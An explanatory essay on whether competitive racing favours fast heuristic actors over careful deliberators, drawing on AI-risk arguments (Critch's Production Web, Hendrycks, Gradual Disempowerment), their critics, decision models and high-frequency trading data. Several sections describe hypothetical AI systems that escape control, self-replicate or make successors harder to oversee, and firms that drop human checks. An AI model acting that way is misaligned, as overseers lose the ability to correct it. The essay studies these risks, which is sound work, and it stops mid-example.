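# Does racing pressure select against careful deliberation in AI agents and organizations?

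## What the question means and who raised it

Racing pressure is the incentive to act, or to release a product, sooner because rivals may do so first. It appears wherever whoever moves first gets something that others then cannot have, such as a trade, a market or a military position. Since about 2021, several AI safety researchers have argued that this pressure will favour fast automated decision-makers over slow, careful ones, and that people will lose their part in decisions because they are slow.

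Suppose a company announces good news, and a share on offer at $100 on a stock exchange is suddenly worth $101. One trading firm's program scans the headline for a few words and sends an order at once. Another firm's program reads the whole statement, compares it with earlier ones, and sends its order half a second later. Exchanges normally match an offer with the first order that reaches it, so the quick firm gets the share. But when the headline is misleading, the quick firm loses money that the careful firm does not. Which firm comes out ahead over a year depends on how often headlines mislead and how much each mistake costs.

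The claim is that when competition is fast, quick heuristic actors displace slow deliberative ones. Deliberation means the time and computation an actor spends gathering information, comparing options and checking before it acts. A heuristic is a quick rule that uses little information and computation. Latency is the time between an event and the response to it, and the careful firm lost its trade because its latency was half a second longer.

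Fast responses can reflect careful thought, although the claim links speed to shallowness. The quick firm's programmers may have spent a year testing which headlines to trust. This is design-time deliberation, careful thought that people do in advance and build into a fast rule, and an observer who times only the response will miss it. Slow responses don't necessarily reflect care, since some orders are late because they sat in a queue.

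Much of the worry concerns human deliberation that a machine has to wait for. With a human in the loop, the system waits for a person to approve each action, so every action takes at least as long as the approval. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Watching doesn't slow the system in ordinary operation, but the system may do harm before the person steps in. A firm under racing pressure has an obvious reason to move from approving to watching, and later to watch less.

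### Replacement or a change of habit

Care can disappear from a field through selection, which changes who is active as careful actors lose share, money or copies, or leave. It can also disappear through adaptation, when the same actors start to think less.

Suppose two firms each hold half of a market, and one spends ten hours on each decision while the other spends two. The average, weighted by market share, is six hours. A year later it is four. The fall is entirely due to selection if both firms kept their habits but the careful firm shrank to a quarter of the market (a quarter of ten plus three quarters of two is four). It is entirely due to adaptation if both firms kept their shares but the careful one cut its ten hours to six.

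Evolutionary biologists describe such changes with the Price equation. For market shares, which always sum to one, it takes a simple form:

change in average z = Cov(w, z) + average of (w × change in z)

The trait z is hours of deliberation here, and w is an actor's growth, its share afterwards divided by its share before. The averages and the covariance (Cov) are weighted by starting shares. The covariance measures selection and is negative when actors who deliberate more grow less. The last term measures adaptation by adding up the changes within each actor. If the careful firm both shrinks to a quarter of the market and cuts its hours to six, the average falls by three hours, two from selection and one from adaptation.

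To show selection, an investigator has to measure how much each actor deliberates at the start, track shares, entries and exits, and rule out other reasons for the careful actors to shrink, such as higher wage costs. To show adaptation, the investigator has to follow the same actors through a change in pressure. An industry-wide average isn't enough to show either. An experiment in which one AI model answers worse when given less time can't show that careful models lose customers, no matter how often someone repeats it. Whether a change counts as selection or adaptation also depends on who counts as the actor. When a company replaces a slow, careful model with a fast one, the company has adapted, but the slow model has been selected against.

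### The argument as its authors give it

Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, described a fictional economy called the Production Web. Software companies sell tools that recommend business decisions, and managers discover that the tools can manage their staff directly. Companies that do not automate fall behind, so the others follow. The most automated companies close deals fastest and begin to trade mainly with one another. Human-run banks are too slow for them, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail they would have audited. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies serve humanity or only keep it content. Eventually the companies use up resources that people need to live.

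Nobody in the story chooses how it ends. Critch retells it with software replacing engineers before managers, and again with banks that automate themselves, and the ending stays the same. In the bank version, countries with strict rules loosen them or become less significant. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach the same end whichever agents carry out which steps. Competitive pressure keeps the process moving toward that end by eliminating slower ways of producing. Critch credits earlier writers with parts of the idea, including the blogger Scott Alexander, who in 2016 described an "ascended economy" of companies operating without people.

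According to Critch, the outcome is the same whether new banks replace the old ones or the old ones change their habits. But the difference matters when choosing a remedy, because a bank that dropped its checks can restore them when the pressure eases, while a bank that closed cannot.

His other story, the Flash War, is about human approval. Two countries each build an AI system to detect attacks. In one version, the systems retaliate automatically. In the other, people monitor the output, under public instructions to retaliate with everything they have if they perceive an attack. A malfunction starts a catastrophic war in both versions. Although people are involved in the second, they hardly deliberate, because their response was decided in advance. Critch's stories show how such a sequence could happen, but not how likely it is.

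Two years later Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, put the argument in biological terms in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. He expects AI systems to meet all three, because there will be many different systems, developers build new ones on old ones, and users and rivals copy what works.

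The same process reduces human oversight. At first, people check the AI's outputs carefully. After months or years without an error that needs correcting, the firm drops the checks for efficiency. Then it gives the AI vaguer tasks. For example, a company whose AI has spent a year writing good advertisements from detailed descriptions may find it more efficient to ask for a whole new campaign. Companies and countries that hold back from delegating in this way lose to their competitors.

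Such a clean record can be weak evidence about whether a check was worth keeping. If the check would catch a disaster on one day in a thousand, the firm still has about a 69% chance (0.999 to the power of 365) of going a whole year with no disaster to catch.

Hendrycks draws his evidence from the history of AI. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. Deep learning systems such as AlphaZero, which taught itself chess by playing against itself, are more capable but much harder to inspect. Developers gave up this safety property because deep learning worked better, not because it answered sooner, so the example is weak evidence about haste. His main conclusion is also broader than haste. He expects the AI agents that spread to be "selfish", meaning that they propagate at people's expense, whether or not they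 intend to. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, also applies the word to AIs that help people build more intelligent but less interpretable AIs.

One of his figures suggests that acting quickly need not mean thinking less. Microprocessors run roughly a million to a billion times faster than neurons, and at a million times faster, a machine would have the equivalent of 11 days of thought for every second that passes. Such a machine could respond first and still deliberate more than any person. Human deliberation would lose ground, but deliberation in general might not.

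*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from firms to the economy, culture and the state. It argues that these systems serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems cannot run without human work and thought. Once machines do the work more competitively, the systems no longer need people, and people become less able to steer them as they lose income and bargaining power. Firms that keep strict human oversight fall behind firms that hand control to AI, and decision-makers who resist the pressure are eventually replaced by those who do not. The paper also argues that people cannot simply rely on the state for protection, because the firms that gain from replacing them can spend their new wealth on shaping policy and public opinion. The argument does not depend on a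 sudden leap in what AI can do.

Kulveit and colleagues list several advantages of AI labour besides speed. Firms can copy it for the cost of computing, it doesn't tire, and it requires no minimum wage or social security contributions. Firms and workers also stop investing in human skills that they expect machines to replace. So if firms with human overseers do shrink, slowness may not be the cause, and a rule that slowed every firm down would not change the wage bill.

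### Is it natural selection?

The comparison with evolution has drawn most of the criticism. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson rejects all biological metaphors for engineered systems. Bryson (2025) argues in *Engineering and Responsibility* that the power to engineer a thing brings a kind of responsibility that people do not have towards true evolution.

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2024), in *The Selfish Machine?*, take the comparison more seriously but dispute what Hendrycks concludes from it. They say AI development may well meet Lewontin's conditions, but so does dog breeding, in which breeders decide which dogs reproduce and many breeds have become meek and obedient. People likewise decide which AI systems to build, copy and release; GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild. They argue that Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to include breeding,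 then draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection. They accept his conclusion for AI that escapes human control and reproduces by itself in competition with other AI. They also warn that domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since an army could breed it for lethality.

Competition between firms does not have to make products less safe either. Aviation became much safer while airlines competed for market share, and nuclear power became safer too, despite early predictions that rival providers would cut corners. Boudry and Friederich attribute this to passengers who care about safety, strict regulation, and liability for accidents. They admit that AI is a harder case. A reactor can fail in a limited number of well-understood ways, while general-purpose AI can fail in a great many, and its makers often cannot explain how it works.

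If people choose which systems survive, the dispute about haste becomes one about what those people want, and a buyer under racing pressure may want a fast system. Passengers hear about crashes, but someone who buys automated decisions sees their speed every day and may learn only after an accident that checks were missing.

A later exchange came close to this point. In April 2026, *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry) distinguished "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Boudry replied that today's AI remains thoroughly domesticated. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) answered that breeding can also go wrong, because breeders of complex systems can judge only outward behaviour, and such tests are poor at revealing rare catastrophic failures.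 In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry grants that this is probably true and carries some risk, but notes that dog breeders worked in the same ignorance for millennia. He supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, but still denies that present systems have any interests of their own.

Müller and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument, at least about haste. Checking is largely meant to catch rare failures, and a badly bred dog can harm far fewer people than a faulty AI system could. But their distinction is hard to apply, and Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, ask for measurable criteria before regulators rely on it.

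In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) made the more basic objection that Hendrycks reached an extreme conclusion without a formal model, though biology and economics have many. Cowen wanted any such model to assume that people will reproduce and recommend the AIs that please them, at least early on, and that most people do not look for ruthless assistants. He also wanted it to assume that people can set terms for an AI, as they do for an employee, and stop investing in one that shirks.

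In 2026 the research group EleutherAI published a model of roughly this kind. It divides the AI labour that builds future AI into a cooperative pool and an uncooperative pool, whose work makes later systems harder to oversee and correct. Hendrycks thinks uncooperative AI will probably spread better. The group leaves that question open, and its central estimate gives neither pool an advantage, with wide ranges in both directions. The uncooperative share in the model still settles at about 25% of AI labour, because cooperative work accidentally produces some uncooperative systems and developers catch and fix only part of the problem. That is well above the 10% that the group treats as high risk. The share drops to just under 10% if these accidents happen half as often as estimated, if uncooperative systems spread about 30% less effectively than cooperative ones, or if detection and repair work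 three to six times better.

The group acknowledges that these numbers rest on the crude assumption that all misbehaviour passes itself on to later systems. The model's more useful result is that a population can drift far from cooperation even when neither side is better at spreading, so such drift does not prove that selection caused it. The model has no variable for how long anyone deliberates, so Cowen's request remains unmet on haste, although formal models of races between AI developers do include a choice between speed and safety.

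### What to settle in a real case

Whether careful actors lose in a particular contest depends on facts that none of these arguments supplies. Someone judging a real case, or setting the safeguards for one, has to settle the following:

1. Does the payoff depend on acting before rivals, or only on meeting a deadline that rivals cannot move? If being first does pay, does it pay more than the worse judgement costs?
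2. Does the fast actor really think less, or did its designers do the thinking beforehand? Trading and military decisions both turn on this.
3. When time runs short, does an AI agent lose only accuracy, or does it also behave less safely?
4. Among organizations in a race, do the careful ones shrink and leave, or do all of them cut their checks?
5. Can a person approve each action in time? If a person can only watch and intervene, how much harm can the system do first?
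6. Which safety tests must a developer finish before release, whatever the date?
7. Which rules would make being first worth less?

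## How to tell whether a contest rewards speed over judgement

Four questions show whether a contest is likely to reward haste:

1. Does the payoff depend on the order of arrival? A stock exchange gives the share to the first order that reaches it, but an examiner gives the same marks to the first student who finishes and the last.
2. How much does extra thought improve the decision? It may turn a guess into near certainty, or it may change nothing.
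3. How fast does the opportunity decay? Researchers have timed this in trading races, and some benchmarks for AI agents imitate it by paying less for later answers.
4. Who bears the cost of errors? People who pay for their own mistakes have a reason to slow down, and people who can pass the bill to others have less of one.

A contest rewards speed over judgement most when being first matters, deliberation adds little, the opportunity vanishes quickly and other people bear the consequences of mistakes. Most real contests meet some of these conditions but not others, so it helps to quantify each one.

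Competition does not always reward speed, and without that reward it can either increase or reduce searching and evidence gathering. In *Evidence Gathering under Competitive and Noncompetitive Rewards*, Brookins, Brown and Ryvkin (2024) asked people to predict whether most of 15 hidden cards were red or green. Turning over more cards made a prediction safer but left less for later predictions, and the task did not reward answering before a rival. When participants knew nothing about their peers, those who competed for their pay tended to gather more evidence than those who did not. When they could see both what their peers did and how well they scored, the competitors gathered less. In the model in *Search Contests* (2026), competition reduces search because it lowers the expected gain from winning.

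*Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game* (Tiokhin and Derex, 2019) describes an experiment that rewarded being first. Participants uncovered squares in a 25-square grid, one per second, and guessed the grid's majority colour. Some played alone. Others played against the recorded guesses of an earlier participant, and scored nothing on a grid if that person had guessed it correctly sooner. Participants with a rival uncovered fewer squares before guessing and made more mistakes. In another version, people could uncover squares faster by doing sums faster, but there was no evidence that competition made them work harder.

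Whether a contest rewards speed over judgement also depends on what the loser keeps. In *The Janus face of Darwinian competition*, Hintze, Phillips and Hertwig (2015) simulated the evolution of programs that could sample an urn of unknown value before choosing between it and an urn they already held. Programs without a direct rival evolved to sample often, especially when the samples varied a lot. When two programs competed for the same new urn and the loser kept its old one, they still evolved to do some sampling. But when a program could take its rival's urn and leave its own behind, the programs evolved to take only one sample, the minimum the rules allowed. They earned 2.49 on average, against 2.5 for random choice. The drop to one sample is better evidence than these earnings that the contest rewarded speed, because two programs that can only swap two urns share the same total however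 well they choose.

### Why better decisions take longer

Psychologists and neuroscientists often describe the trade-off between speed and accuracy with the drift-diffusion model. A decision-maker has to choose between two answers. Its belief starts somewhere between two thresholds, one for each answer, and every piece of evidence nudges it up or down. The evidence is noisy, but on average it pushes towards the correct answer. The decision comes when the belief reaches a threshold. In symbols, the belief X changes according to

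dX = μ dt + √(2D) dW

where μ is the drift (the strength of the evidence), D is the amount of noise, and W is a random walk in continuous time. The thresholds lie at +θ and −θ. If they are far apart, noise seldom carries the belief all the way to the wrong one, but reaching either takes longer. For a decision-maker that starts in the middle,

chance of being right = 1 / (1 + e^(−μθ/D))

average time = (θ/μ) × (2 × chance of being right − 1)

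When μ and D both equal 1, a decision-maker that gets 70% of its decisions right takes 0.34 units of time per decision on average. One that gets 85% right takes 1.21, and one that gets 95% right takes 2.65. The most accurate takes nearly eight times as long as the least accurate, and going from 85% to 95% adds more time than going from 70% to 85%.

People can move their thresholds. In *A drift–diffusion decomposition of conditions that influence shallow (“good enough”) processing*, listeners set their thresholds further apart when instructions favoured accuracy than when they favoured speed.

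Someone without rivals may also have good reason to hurry. *Optimizing sequential decisions in the drift-diffusion model* (2018) measures success by the reward rate, which is the chance of being right divided by the total of the decision time and the wait before the next decision. The reward rate is highest at an accuracy of about 90% if that wait is ten time units, but at only about 61% if it is one unit, because many rough guesses then bring more reward than a few good ones. The formula has no penalty for an error beyond the missed reward.

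Accuracy is also worth more in some decisions than in others. Pirrone, Stafford and Marshall (2014), in *When natural selection should optimize speed-accuracy trade-offs*, point out that an animal choosing between two equally good pieces of food should take either one at once. An animal deciding whether a predator is near loses a meal if it reacts to a false alarm, but loses its life if it misses a real predator. So the second question in the test is how much the outcome improves, which may be very little even when accuracy improves a lot.

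Racing also favours agents that start out leaning towards an answer, even a wrong one. In *Fast decisions reflect biases; slow decisions do not*, Linn, Lawley and colleagues (2024) studied groups of agents that use the same decision thresholds but start with different beliefs. In one simulated group of 10,000, each agent had an even chance of starting undecided or halfway to the wrong answer. The first to decide took about 0.01 time units and was wrong, while the last took about 10 and was right. A single agent that starts halfway to the wrong answer still has a 46% chance of reaching the right one. But the first of thousands to decide is almost always an agent that noise carried the short distance to the nearest threshold before much evidence had arrived.

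In groups of ten or more, the agents with the strongest initial bias usually decide first, and in groups of about a hundred they almost always do. The last agents to decide choose as if they had started without a bias. A contest that rewards only the first to act can therefore reward bias even if nobody lowers their threshold for deciding.

The model has two important exceptions. If no agent starts with a bias, the first to decide is as accurate as the last. Early deciders do well when their bias favors the right answer, as it may when it comes from earlier experience. The model's agents also ignore one another, unlike real traders and companies.

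Outside the model, a decision may be fast because it is easy. *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (2015) discusses experimental data in which people decided faster, on average, when they picked the option they usually preferred than when they picked the other.

### What being first is worth

Suppose a fast actor is right 70% of the time and a slow one 95%. A right act earns 1 and a wrong one costs c. The average earnings per act are

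fast: 0.7 − 0.3c

slow: 0.95 − 0.05c

The slow actor's decisions are worth more however large c, the loss from an error, is. But if only the first to act gets the opportunity, the slow actor earns nothing, and the fast one profits as long as c is below 7/3, or about 2.3.

At c = 4 the fast actor loses 0.5 per round, so it will run out of money unless it changes how it acts. The slow actor would have earned 0.75 from the same opportunities. Suppose half the loss from each of the fast actor's errors falls on other people. The fast actor then pays only 2 per error and earns 0.1 per round, while the others lose 0.6. It can carry on indefinitely, even though the combined loss is still 0.5 per round.

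A slow actor does better when opportunities last. At c = 1, the fast actor earns 0.4 per round, and the slow one earns 0.9 whenever the opportunity is still there. The slow actor therefore earns more on average if the opportunity remains more than 44% of the time (0.4/0.9). Tiokhin and Derex's scoring rule gave slow actors some chance, because a late guess still counted if the rival had guessed wrong. Against a rival who is right 70% of the time, that happens in only 30% of rounds. Waiting to be 95% accurate would then earn 0.27 per round, less than the 0.4 from guessing first with 70% accuracy.

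The rules can also reward finishing first without rewarding haste. *Sequential Binary Hypothesis Testing with Competing Agents under Information Asymmetry* (2025) describes a contest in which the first agent to stop gathering evidence wins only if its probability of error is below a limit. If the limit were 10%, an agent that is wrong 30% of the time could not win, however early it answered.

### From payoffs to population shares

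If actors who earn more gain share, these payoffs also determine who will be around later. The replicator equation, a standard tool of evolutionary game theory, gives the rate at which the slow type's share x changes:

rate of change of x = x × (1 − x) × (slow type's average payoff − fast type's average payoff)

To apply it, suppose that two randomly chosen actors compete for each opportunity. A fast actor always arrives before a slow one, and the opportunity is still there for the slow one with probability q. Two actors of the same type arrive together, and one of them gets the opportunity at random while the other gets nothing. Four combinations of c and q show the possible outcomes.

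| Cost of an error (c) | Chance that the opportunity is still there (q) | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | The fast type takes over |
| 0.5 | 40% | Both survive, with about 52% slow |
| 1 | 0% | The slow type takes over if it starts above 80%; below that, the fast type does |
| 1 | 30% | The slow type takes over |

Both types survive when each does better than the other while it is rare, which is the general condition that *On Adaptive-Gain Control of Replicator Dynamics in Population Games* (2023) gives for two competing strategies. F and S are what the fast and slow types earn per act. A lone fast actor among slow ones earns F, while the slow ones earn S/2 each. A lone slow actor among fast ones earns qS, while the fast ones earn F/2 each. So the types coexist if F > S/2 and qS > F/2. At c = 0.5 this requires q to be above about 30%. At c = 1 they cannot coexist, because F (0.4)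 is less than S/2 (0.45).

In the last row of the table, a slow newcomer to a mostly fast population does better than the typical fast actor, even though 30% is below the 44% at which slowness starts to be an advantage. The newcomer earns 0.27, which is less than the fast actor it meets. But fast actors usually meet each other, and then they earn only 0.2 each.

Slow actors need opportunities that fast actors leave behind, so coexistence also depends on the assumption that an actor who misses out goes away. If everyone waited for a second chance, one type would always take over.

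*Evolutionary game dynamics of controlled and automatic decision-making* (Toupo, Strogatz and colleagues, 2015) applies the same equation to two types of foragers. "Automatic" agents get food faster and eat it at once, while "controlled" agents get less but ration it. Controlled agents win when food is scarce and the speed advantage is small, and automatic agents win when food is plentiful and the advantage is large. The two types can coexist when food is plentiful but the advantage is small. When food is scarce and the advantage is large, which type wins depends on the starting mix.

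Tomlin, Rand and colleagues (2015), in *The evolution and devolution of cognitive control*, simulated similar agents and found that larger populations favoured automatic behaviour because agents more often wanted the same food at the same time. In both models, the success of careful agents could also make food more plentiful or the population denser, which helped the fast agents, and the shares of careful and fast agents could then rise and fall in cycles. The speed advantage is an assumption in these models, so the results don't show how often real deliberators lose.

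The replicator equation uses only the difference between the two types' payoffs. A loss that hits both types equally therefore leaves their shares unchanged, so selection cannot remove the actors who caused it. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) analyse a race with this kind of loss. Two firms develop a technology, and each advance by the leader risks a disaster that would end the profits of both. While the risk is low compared with the gains, each firm keeps going whatever its rival does. Once the risk is high enough, each prefers to stop only if its rival stops too.

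If the firms see each other's decisions immediately, both stop by the point where the disaster risk outweighs the proportional gain in profit from going further. If each firm learns too slowly that the other has stopped, both may keep racing until the disaster happens. A firm can't protect itself by holding back alone, because the leader's technology determines the risk for both.

### Fixed deadlines and relative races

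In a relative race, the payoff depends on acting before rivals, however fast everyone is. People often also use "race" for decisions with a fixed deadline, where outside circumstances determine the time limit, such as a missile's flight time. One way to tell them apart is to imagine that every participant became twice as fast. The time available would shrink in a relative race but stay the same under a fixed deadline.

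Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* defines a fixed deadline as one where an action has the same value at any time before the deadline and no effect after it. The paper proves that the best program is then the best decision procedure that finishes in time. Suppose, using numbers from one of the paper's examples, that one procedure takes five seconds and produces decisions worth 0.5 on average, while another takes seven seconds and produces decisions worth 0.7. With six seconds available, only the first finishes in time. A computer twice as fast finishes the second in 3.5 seconds, so it can make better decisions within the same deadline.

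Now suppose a rival will take the opportunity within the next ten seconds, with every moment equally likely. The five-second procedure finishes first half the time, so it is worth 0.25. The seven-second procedure finishes first only 30% of the time, so it is worth 0.21. The five-second procedure is now the better choice, although it would be worse without a rival. If everyone's computer then doubles in speed, the procedures take 2.5 and 3.5 seconds, but the rival acts within five seconds instead of ten. The values are still 0.25 and 0.21, so the faster computers give nobody more time to think.

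In the fixed-deadline version of the drift-diffusion model, described in *Collective Decision-Making in Ideal Networks* (2014), the decision-maker gathers evidence for a set time and then picks whichever answer the evidence favours. A decision-maker that is right 70% of the time would be right 95% of the time if it took in evidence ten times as fast, provided that much evidence were available. *Hitting probabilities for fast stochastic search* (2024) shows that a single decision-maker with a very short deadline follows its initial bias, much like the early deciders in the crowds that Linn and colleagues describe.

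When the reward depends on beating a rival, competitors may not deliberate at all. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (Bai, 2022) models two players who can each study a risky project before launching it or taking a safe alternative. The first to launch earns more than the second, whether the project turns out good or bad, and neither can see what the other is doing. If both start out fairly optimistic, there is an equilibrium in which neither studies the project and each chooses at random between launching it and taking the safe alternative.

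This equilibrium exists even when information is free, because the rival may launch while a player is studying. The model does not discount later payoffs, so doubling both players' learning speed is equivalent to halving the cost of learning. Faster learning for both therefore cannot remove the equilibrium. Players who start more pessimistic do gather information first, so a race does not always eliminate deliberation.

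A machine that thinks far faster than people, like the one in Hendrycks's figures, could deliberate at length before a missile arrived, but it might have to act almost at once against a rival with an equally fast machine.

### Thinking in advance

The main way around the trade-off between speed and judgement is to deliberate at design time, before the contest starts. In Russell and Subramanian's account, the designer compares whole programs over the range of situations they are likely to face and chooses the best one for the available hardware. One of their examples is a machine that must read the address on each letter and send the letter to the right bin before the next one arrives. Its engineers can spend months on the program before the machine is put to use.

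In drift-diffusion terms, such preparation can strengthen the drift by helping the actor learn more from each piece of evidence. It can also move the starting belief closer to the answer that is usually right, so that the bias of early deciders helps them. If preparation raises the fast actor's accuracy from 70% to 95% without slowing it down, the slow actor no longer has better judgement, and the fast actor wins because it deliberated earlier.

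Automatic responses work only in situations that the designers foresaw, or in similar ones. Tomlin and colleagues compare automatic behaviour to compiled code, which is fast but limited in scope, and deliberation to interpreted code, which is slower but more flexible. In some of their simulations, the automatic agents' eating rule could evolve to suit the environment. Deliberating agents still adjusted sooner when conditions changed, and levels of control still rose and fell.

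A good average in a short trial can hide the weakness. Suppose the prepared program gains 1 point for each correct answer. In familiar rounds it is right 95% of the time and loses 1 point for an error, so it averages a gain of 0.9 points per round. In unforeseen rounds it is right only half the time and loses 100 points for an error, so it averages a loss of 49.5. If each round has a one-in-fifty chance of being unforeseen, the program loses about 0.11 points per round overall. Yet a trial of thirty rounds has a 55% chance of including no unforeseen rounds, in which case the program would look excellent.

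Designers can tell the program to stop and ask for help when a situation looks unfamiliar. This works if the program can recognise unfamiliar situations, which is hardest when they resemble familiar ones. When success depends on being faster than rivals, each false alarm also loses the opportunity to a rival, so designers have a reason to make the program less ready to stop. Competing to release programs first also cuts into the months of preparation.

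## What high-frequency trading shows

High-frequency trading firms use computers to buy and sell within fractions of a second, mostly with their own money, and most of them hold few assets at the end of the day. They compete to be faster than one another, and exchanges can record which firm was first to within a millionth of a second. Researchers can therefore measure how much being first is worth, which is guesswork in most fields, but they have much less evidence on how carefully each firm deliberates.

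### How a queue turns microseconds into money

An exchange keeps an order book, which is a list of standing offers to buy and sell each share. An incoming order to buy trades with the cheapest standing offer to sell, and if two offers have the same price, the older one trades first. Traders call this price-time priority. The exchange's computer handles the messages about each share one at a time, so two messages never tie.

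Suppose a firm offers 1,000 shares of a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index at $500.00 each. Futures on the same index then jump in Chicago, and the fund is now worth $500.05. The firm's offer has become a stale quote, a price that reflects old information. The firm tries to cancel it while other firms try to buy. If a buy order arrives before the cancellation, the buyer gains $50 and the firm loses $50. This is called latency arbitrage. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) describes it as an opportunity so mechanical and obvious that firms compete for it mainly on speed.

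Nobody in this race knows anything that the others don't. Someone still profits, because the exchange has to process one message first. Suppose N firms are equally fast and one of them has made the offer. It cancels in time with probability 1/N and otherwise loses an amount L. If it had left the offer to someone else and joined the buyers, it would have won L with probability 1/N. So it makes offers only if R, its income from ordinary customers between one jump and the next, is large enough:

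R − L × (N − 1)/N ≥ L/N, which simplifies to R ≥ L

Ordinary customers therefore pay the full cost of the races through a wider spread (the gap between the prices at which they can buy and sell). A slow firm that never cancels in time loses L at every jump, so it breaks even at R = L and can stay in business. Aquilina and colleagues derive this by extending Budish, Cramton and Shim's earlier model. The condition doesn't depend on how fast the N firms are, so they gain nothing as a group when all of them get faster.

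Each firm still gains by getting ahead of the others. Firms have paid for microwave links between markets, undersea cables, space next to exchanges and on their roofs, and chips with the trading rule built in.

### A record of the losers

Ordinary market data show trades and changes to the order book, so they don't show a firm's attempt that came too late. Aquilina and colleagues used 2.2 billion messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange that Britain's financial regulator had obtained with its legal powers. The messages cover the 350 largest listed companies on 43 trading days in 2015 and include the exchange's replies to firms that were too late to buy or cancel.

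The researchers counted a race when at least two participants tried to take or cancel offers in the same share at the same price, and some succeeded and some failed. The second message also had to come so soon after the first that its sender could not have been reacting to it. The maximum gap was the time the exchange took to process the first message, typically about 150 microseconds (millionths of a second), plus the 29 microseconds the quickest trader needed to respond.

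The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The most common margin between the winner and the first loser was 5 to 10 microseconds, and the average was 79 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the loser's message had reached the exchange first, but small random delays inside the exchange's systems reversed the order. Races in a typical FTSE 100 share took up a total of 0.043 seconds a day but accounted for about 22% of its trading volume.

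Six firms won 82% of the races and lost 87% of them, which is possible because a race can have several losers. They won and lost so often because few others were fast enough to compete. They took about 80% of the offers accepted in races but supplied only 42% of them, so much of the profit came from slower participants.

An average race was worth only about £2, and in about a fifth of races the winner would have lost money if it had closed its position a second later. Race profits came to about 0.5 basis points of the value traded outside races, or 50p on a £10,000 trade. Investors paid a spread of just over 3 basis points, so Aquilina and colleagues calculate that removing the races, for instance by matching orders in batches, would reduce that spread by 17%. They estimate race profits across the world's stock markets at about $5 billion a year, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion.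 This estimate is the least certain, because it is extrapolated from one exchange in one autumn. It also leaves out futures, bonds and currencies, where similar races take place.

### What the fastest firms do better

*Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* (Baron, Brogaard and colleagues, 2017) tested whether relative speed predicts profit among 16 high-frequency firms trading 25 large Swedish shares from 2010 to 2014. It estimated each firm's reaction time by measuring how soon the firm could send a new order after someone traded against one of its standing offers.

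Adjusted for differences in trading style, average daily revenue was about 10,900 kronor for firms outside the five fastest, about 26,300 for firms ranked second to fifth, and about 51,000 for the fastest. Once rank was accounted for, a firm's reaction time in microseconds no longer predicted its revenue. The fastest firm's reaction time fell from about 62 microseconds to about 10 over the five years, but the industry's total revenue did not fall, as one would expect when firms compete on relative speed.

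When the Stockholm exchange began selling faster connections in 2011 and again in 2012, the firms that moved up in speed rank improved their revenue more than those that moved down. This is some evidence that a higher rank itself raises revenue and isn't merely a sign of good management. But the comparison includes only seven changes of rank, and Baron and colleagues call the result suggestive.

The fastest firms earned more because they traded more. They did not earn reliably more per krona traded, so Baron and colleagues conclude that they processed information no more accurately than the slower firms. They don't seem to have processed it less accurately either, as they would have to for this evidence to support the claim that racing selects against careful deliberation.

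New entrants were typically slower, earned less and were more likely to leave, which is some evidence of selection for speed, though inexperience could explain part of the pattern. The pattern is not evidence of selection against deliberation, because nobody measured how much each firm deliberated. Only about half of the firms reacted at near the top speed, and some took around half a second. Baron and colleagues suggest that such firms may use their computers for other things, such as combining information from news feeds.

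### Where the deliberation went

A program that snipes stale quotes does very little computation when it acts, because people have already done most of the thinking. They have worked out how closely the fund follows the Chicago futures, how often a jump reverses within a second, and how large a jump must be to cover the fees. A careful firm tests the resulting rule on past prices, then on prices not used to design it, and then in the market with small orders. Its engineers simplify the rule until it runs fast enough, and other staff set limits at which it must stop. Aquilina and colleagues consider skilled people perhaps the most important investment that firms make in the speed race.

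Competition can reward care in choosing a trading threshold, since a bad one loses money many times a day. But nobody can work out in advance whether a particular company will sell more next year. Answering that question takes fresh research, and the evidence that racing pressure selects against careful deliberation is stronger for this kind of work.

Weller (2018), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Reduce Information Acquisition?*, used 54,879 stock-quarters (each covering one stock for three months) to measure how much of the news in a company's scheduled announcement its share price already reflected in the weeks before. If investors have done their research, the price moves early and changes little at the announcement. When algorithmic trading was one standard deviation higher, prices reflected 9% to 13% less of the news in advance. For example, a price that would otherwise have reflected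 40% of the news would reflect about 35% or 36%.

A common explanation is that trading programs detect an informed investor's buying and push the price up before the investor has finished. The investor's research then earns less, and people do less of this research. But Weller's measure covers computer-driven trading in general, so it can't show how much of the drop comes from the race for speed.

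Quick signals can also crowd out research when no trader detects another's orders. *Data abundance and asset price informativeness* (Dugast and Foucault, 2018) models a market in which filtering the noise out of data takes time, so imprecise signals are available before precise ones. When the imprecise signals get cheaper, more people trade on them early, which moves the price and leaves less profit for anyone who waits for the precise signal.

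A small example shows how prices can end up worse. A share is worth either $100 or $110, with equal probability, and trades at $105. An analyst can learn the true value through research that costs $4.50 per share traded. Trading on that knowledge earns $5 per share before the research cost, so the analyst does the research, and the price eventually reaches the true value.

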